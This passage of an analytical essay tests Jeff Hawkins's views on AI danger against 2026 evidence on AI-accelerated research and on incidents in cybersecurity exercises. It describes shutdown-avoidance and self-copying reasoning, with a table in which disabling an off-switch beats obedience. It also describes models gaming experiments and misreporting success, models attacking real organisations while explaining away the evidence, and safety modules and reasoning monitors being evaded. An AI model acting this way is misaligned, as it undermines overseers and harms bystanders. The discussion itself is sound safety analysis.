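The most direct evidence on the whole loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in the data behind this conclusion, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

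METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This counts against the simple form of the resource argument, because progress sped up without a matching increase in the growth rate of training compute, though compute was still growing.

METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to the company's systems and unreleased models. The unreleased models matter to the result because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace.

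An acceleration can also come from a good human idea. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because people had invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR likewise thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the speed-up of late 2025.

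A single doubling of the pace is compatible with Hawkins's argument. In the growth equation it doubles *k* and leaves *p* unchanged, which is close to his concession that self-improving computers would "just get there a bit faster". Human researchers also remain in charge. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". His "never" would be harder to defend if the factor of two kept rising as the models improved. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

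In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates how much the researchers themselves must have sped up. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour, so under the equal-weights formula labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the present figure at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

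The same calculation could also support Hawkins. A tenfold gain in labour has only doubled progress because of limited computing power and harder problems, much as he would expect. These constraints slow growth, but whether they prevent runaway growth depends on how fast the labour gain itself increases, and Cotra expects it to keep increasing.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress is observed or expected to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In early November the company wrote in its S-1 securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress,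 rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### Evidence on the other side

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. According to FutureSearch, the model's documentation lists the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

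This faster progress required more resources, as Hawkins's resource argument would lead one to expect. Then, in an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Either much changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps people build its successors. The October report deserves more weight because it was based on measurements, but the laboratory may have progressed since then.

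Tests of AI working alone give less support to the idea of an imminent explosion. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

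Newer models, whose training data probably included the human paper, did better but still fell short, so they had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as coming up with a new one. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure in two case studies. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

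These findings are compatible with METR's, because a tool can double the output of the people who direct it and still be a poor researcher by itself. They also show that no system Epoch AI tested in October 2026 met Hawkins's definition, in which intelligent machines design intelligent machines. They are weaker support for "never", because the obstacles Epoch AI found were poor judgement and misleading reports of success, neither of which follows from slow training or scarce resources. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and Epoch AI plans to repeat the test.

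## Would intelligent machines threaten people?

If Hawkins's forecast is right, people will eventually live alongside machines more intelligent than themselves, even without runaway growth. He did not expect the machines to turn against people. He argues in his books and talks that intelligence and the wish to dominate come from different parts of the brain, and that engineers need to copy only the part that produces intelligence.

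### The argument about the old brain

Hawkins calls everything outside the neocortex the "old brain" and says it produces hunger, fear and the other basic drives. The neocortex learns a model of the world, which he compares to a map in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). People can use a map for good or ill, but "a map has no motivations on its own".

He illustrates the division of labour with an imaginary conversation. The old brain announces that it is hungry. The neocortex calmly replies that it knows of two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that in effect order the neocortex to drop the second plan. All the fear in this exchange comes from the old brain. The argument then runs:

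1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, which is the neocortex's job.
2. A model has no goals of its own, and drives come from the old brain.
3. Engineers can build a machine that has a neocortex and no old brain.
4. So an intelligent machine will not try to dominate people, or to save itself, unless someone builds the motive in.

Hawkins has long held this general view. According to Montana State University's notes on *On Intelligence*, he thought in 2004 that intelligent machines would not act like humans. In Recode Decode's *Donna Dubinsky and Jeff Hawkins, co-founders, Numenta* (2016), he and his business partner explained why nobody should fear a machine takeover. He seemed more worried about people. According to Numenta's *Jeff and Donna on Recode Decode Podcast*, he asked in the same interview how humanity could embrace more of the new brain and shed more of the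 old.

Neuroscientists have good reasons to object to this anatomy, since birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex, and "old" structures such as the thalamus take part in human thought. But the argument depends only on a learning system being separable from whatever sets its goals, and engineers can separate the two even if evolution did not. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anatomy. It argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others.

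Hawkins accepts that a machine with no goals does nothing. He writes that nobody would want to send robot builders to Mars "only to find them lying around in the sunlight all day". Useful machines will therefore have goals, and his conclusion depends on what those goals would lead them to do.

### Self-replication

At a Silicon Valley conference in December 2014, Hawkins said that artificial intelligence is not inherently dangerous but that the ability to self-replicate is, according to *Reverse engineering the neural cortex*. This is sensible as far as it goes. A virus has no intelligence, yet a single one can lead to millions of infections because its copies make more copies. A highly intelligent machine that can't copy itself remains one machine, which people can find and unplug.

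The distinction is harder to maintain for software. An animal needs elaborate biology to reproduce, but a trained model is a file, and a program with access to that file and enough spare computers has the means to copy itself. Copies of large models could run only where there was enough specialised hardware. Hawkins argued in 2021 that a machine would still not want to replicate unless someone had designed it to.

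### How a harmless task could lead to harm

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already challenged that kind of answer, first in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI and then in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared a few months before the *Spectrum* survey. He argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to protect itself, gain resources and keep its goal unchanged, because doing so helps it succeed. Researchers now call these aims instrumental goals. His example was a robot built to play chess, which has reason to avoid being switched off because it could then no longer play. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will appear unless designers counteract them, rather than emotions.

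Suppose a machine has 100 days to transcribe a million pages of old parish registers, at 10,000 pages a day, and its only goal is to transcribe as many as possible. Each morning there is a 1% chance that its owners will switch it off for good and use the computer for something else. The chance that it is still running on day *t* is 0.99^*t*, and adding up the expected pages for each day gives the first line of the table.

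| Plan | Expected pages |
|---|---|
| Do the work and leave the switch alone | About 628,000 |
| Spend the first day disabling the switch, then work | About 980,000 |
| Copy itself onto nine more computers and finish in ten days | About 947,000 |

The machine would get more pages transcribed by disabling the switch or copying itself than by obeying. That is reason enough for it to do either, even though nobody gave it a fear of death or a wish to reproduce and it isn't hostile to its owners. If this is right, Hawkins cannot treat self-replication as a separate danger that designers avoid simply by not building it in.

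The example assumes a machine that can foresee what its owners may do, has the means to interfere, and whose only goal is pages. A machine that counted only today's pages would not spend a day disabling the switch. A penalty worth 400,000 pages for disabling the switch or making copies would also make obedience the best plan, but the designers would have to anticipate indirect methods too, such as hiding mistakes that might lead the owners to stop the job. So Omohundro's argument implies that designers have to build safety into intelligent machines, though it does not prove that the machines will be dangerous. Hawkins thinks they would be dangerous only if designers made them so.

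Hawkins replied to this type of worry in *A Thousand Brains*. He thinks it depends on two unlikely conditions. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, and he asks why anyone would design it that way. It would also have to control enough of the world's communications, production and transport to defeat every attempt to stop it. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could blackmail people, but so could a human, which is why launching a missile takes more than one person.

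The first reply misses the point. Nobody designed the transcribing machine to ignore instructions, but it can foresee an instruction to stop, and it decides what to do about it while transcription is still its only goal. The second reply is better, because a machine with a reason to resist may lack the power to do so, and most machines have very little power. But this is an argument about power rather than motives, and it gets weaker as people put machines in charge of more things. According to an article in Scientific American, those who propose to "switch them off" talk as if superintelligent machines would be too stupid to think of that. Hawkins predicts machines more intelligent than people, so he can hardly assume that they would overlook the switch.

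### A critic who shares the brain theory

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, credits Hawkins with getting him interested in brain-like AI. In 2021 he reviewed *A Thousand Brains* and shared the review on Numenta's forum, in a thread called *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. Byrnes more or less accepts that the neocortex runs one general learning algorithm, and he fully agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. He still thinks that machines built on this plan could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

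He begins with the conversation about the tigers. A machine on that pattern has a learner that proposes plans and a second component, which Byrnes calls the Judge, that approves or rejects them. The designers have to decide what goes into the Judge. If it understands the world as well as the learner does, it needs motives of its own, and the designers still have to work out what those should be. If it is a simple program, it has to judge ideas it can't understand. For example, a robot building a Mars colony may need lubricant for a gear in an oxygen machine. A simple Judge has no concept of lubricants, so it must learn to approve of them because they lead, several steps later, to the colony.

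Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong. First, the designers may choose a bad goal. He imagines a machine running a company, with a Judge that approves only of a higher share price. It makes good business decisions for a year or two, but eventually becomes clever enough to work out how to hack the stock exchange. Second, the goal may be fine, but what the Judge has learned to approve of may drift away from it. His example is Hawkins, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and who strongly favours doing so. If a human neocortex can work against the system that supplies its motives, an artificial one might too. This is hard for Hawkins to answer because the evidence comes from his own theory.

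Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safety features, like the system that brakes a car for an obstacle even when the driver doesn't. Byrnes supports safety features but points out that an intelligent machine, unlike a car, might try to get around them. A simple module that stops a machine from copying its own code might work well while the machine is still learning. Later the machine will be far more intelligent than the module, and if it has a reason to copy itself, it will look for a way around it. Byrnes concludes that the machine would have to want the module to work, and nobody yet knows how to reliably give a machine that motive.

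A member of Numenta's forum accused Byrnes of spreading fear and misunderstanding where motivation comes from. The member argued that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, make decisions, but reward and punishment signals from elsewhere provide the motivation. This account may be more accurate than Byrnes's, but an engineer would still have to choose the signals.

A more promising defence of Hawkins is that engineers could leave out the Judge and build a system that, like a map, only models the world, and use it to answer questions. Byrnes was once keen on this idea but gave it up, partly because he came to think that hard reasoning itself depends on rewards, which teach a system which lines of thought to pursue and when to abandon one. He admits he may be wrong about this. He also came to think that such a system would be less safe than he had hoped, and he doubts people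 will be satisfied with machines that only answer questions. He seems to be right about that last point, because companies now run models that act for many hours without human intervention.

### The conversation with Sam Harris

Hawkins defended his view in July 2021 on the podcast of Sam Harris, a writer who thinks AI may be very dangerous. The topics listed for the episode, *The Future of Intelligence* (Harris, 2021), include the difference between bad outcomes and existential risk, which is a threat to humanity's survival or whole future. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand what was happening inside them. He also argued that anything so complex must offer countless ways to stumble into disaster, however careful its makers are.

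Hawkins acknowledged a risk but denied that it was existential. He argued that the machines would have only the part of the brain that people chose to give them. He said those who fear extinction "don't understand what intelligence is" and are thinking of how humans have treated animals and one another. People could put bad things into computers, he said, just as they could make bad cars, "but we don't do that".

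Carmakers have made plenty of bad cars, mostly unintentionally. Harris was asking about this kind of mistake, but Hawkins's answer was about intentions. The Scientific American article gives a better answer, which is that companies have a commercial reason to make their robots safe. If one badly designed domestic robot cooks the family cat for dinner, nobody will buy domestic robots. But this incentive works best for faults that show up early and do limited damage, and Harris was worried about faults that show up late and do severe damage.

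Hawkins told Harris that he worries about the subject a lot and doesn't want to do "something stupid". He sounds more worried than he did in 2008, when he said that machines would pose no threat to humanity. His argument about motives did not change, and he may have been clarifying his position rather than retreating from it, since a machine can threaten some people without threatening humanity.

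### What happened in the 2026 tests

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that came close to a real test. Claude models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve secret information from a practice target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents in July. The company then thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was a simulation. In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment, a study of whether the models had behaved as their makers intended, and said that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that the models had pursued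 the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Anthropic studied only the first three incidents in depth, and arranged for METR to investigate all four independently.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful software in a public repository, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were not. Anthropic's researchers then reran it from various points in the record, with stronger hints that the targets were real. It acknowledged more readily that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question,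 that the exercise allowed the attack. A third model, an unreleased research model, stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it did not stop in most of the reruns.

Hawkins was right in one respect, since none of these models showed any sign of wanting to rule anybody, and the harm fell far short of a takeover. But his argument that machines won't turn on people unless someone builds in the motive doesn't rule out a machine that harms bystanders while doing its job. Anthropic had asked for an attack on a practice target, not on strangers. When Anthropic searched its training process for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it could not identify a single root cause.

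The incidents only partly support Omohundro. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something it needed for the task, which is resource gathering on a very small scale. But each run involved one copy of a model working alone, and in some cases the models tried to give up the task, which the transcribing machine would never do.

The evidence on safety features also supports both sides. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and one set of those safeguards would have blocked all three incidents studied in depth. These safeguards are much like what Hawkins had in mind with his example of car brakes. However, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Byrnes had warned that clever machines would get past simple safeguards, though he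 meant machines that did so on purpose. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

Hawkins could reply that none of this affects his argument, because he does not count deep-learning systems such as Claude as intelligent, a view he repeats in Life With Machines' *AI Isn’t Intelligent*. That reply would defend his argument but make it much less reassuring, because it would then apply only to machines that nobody has built yet.
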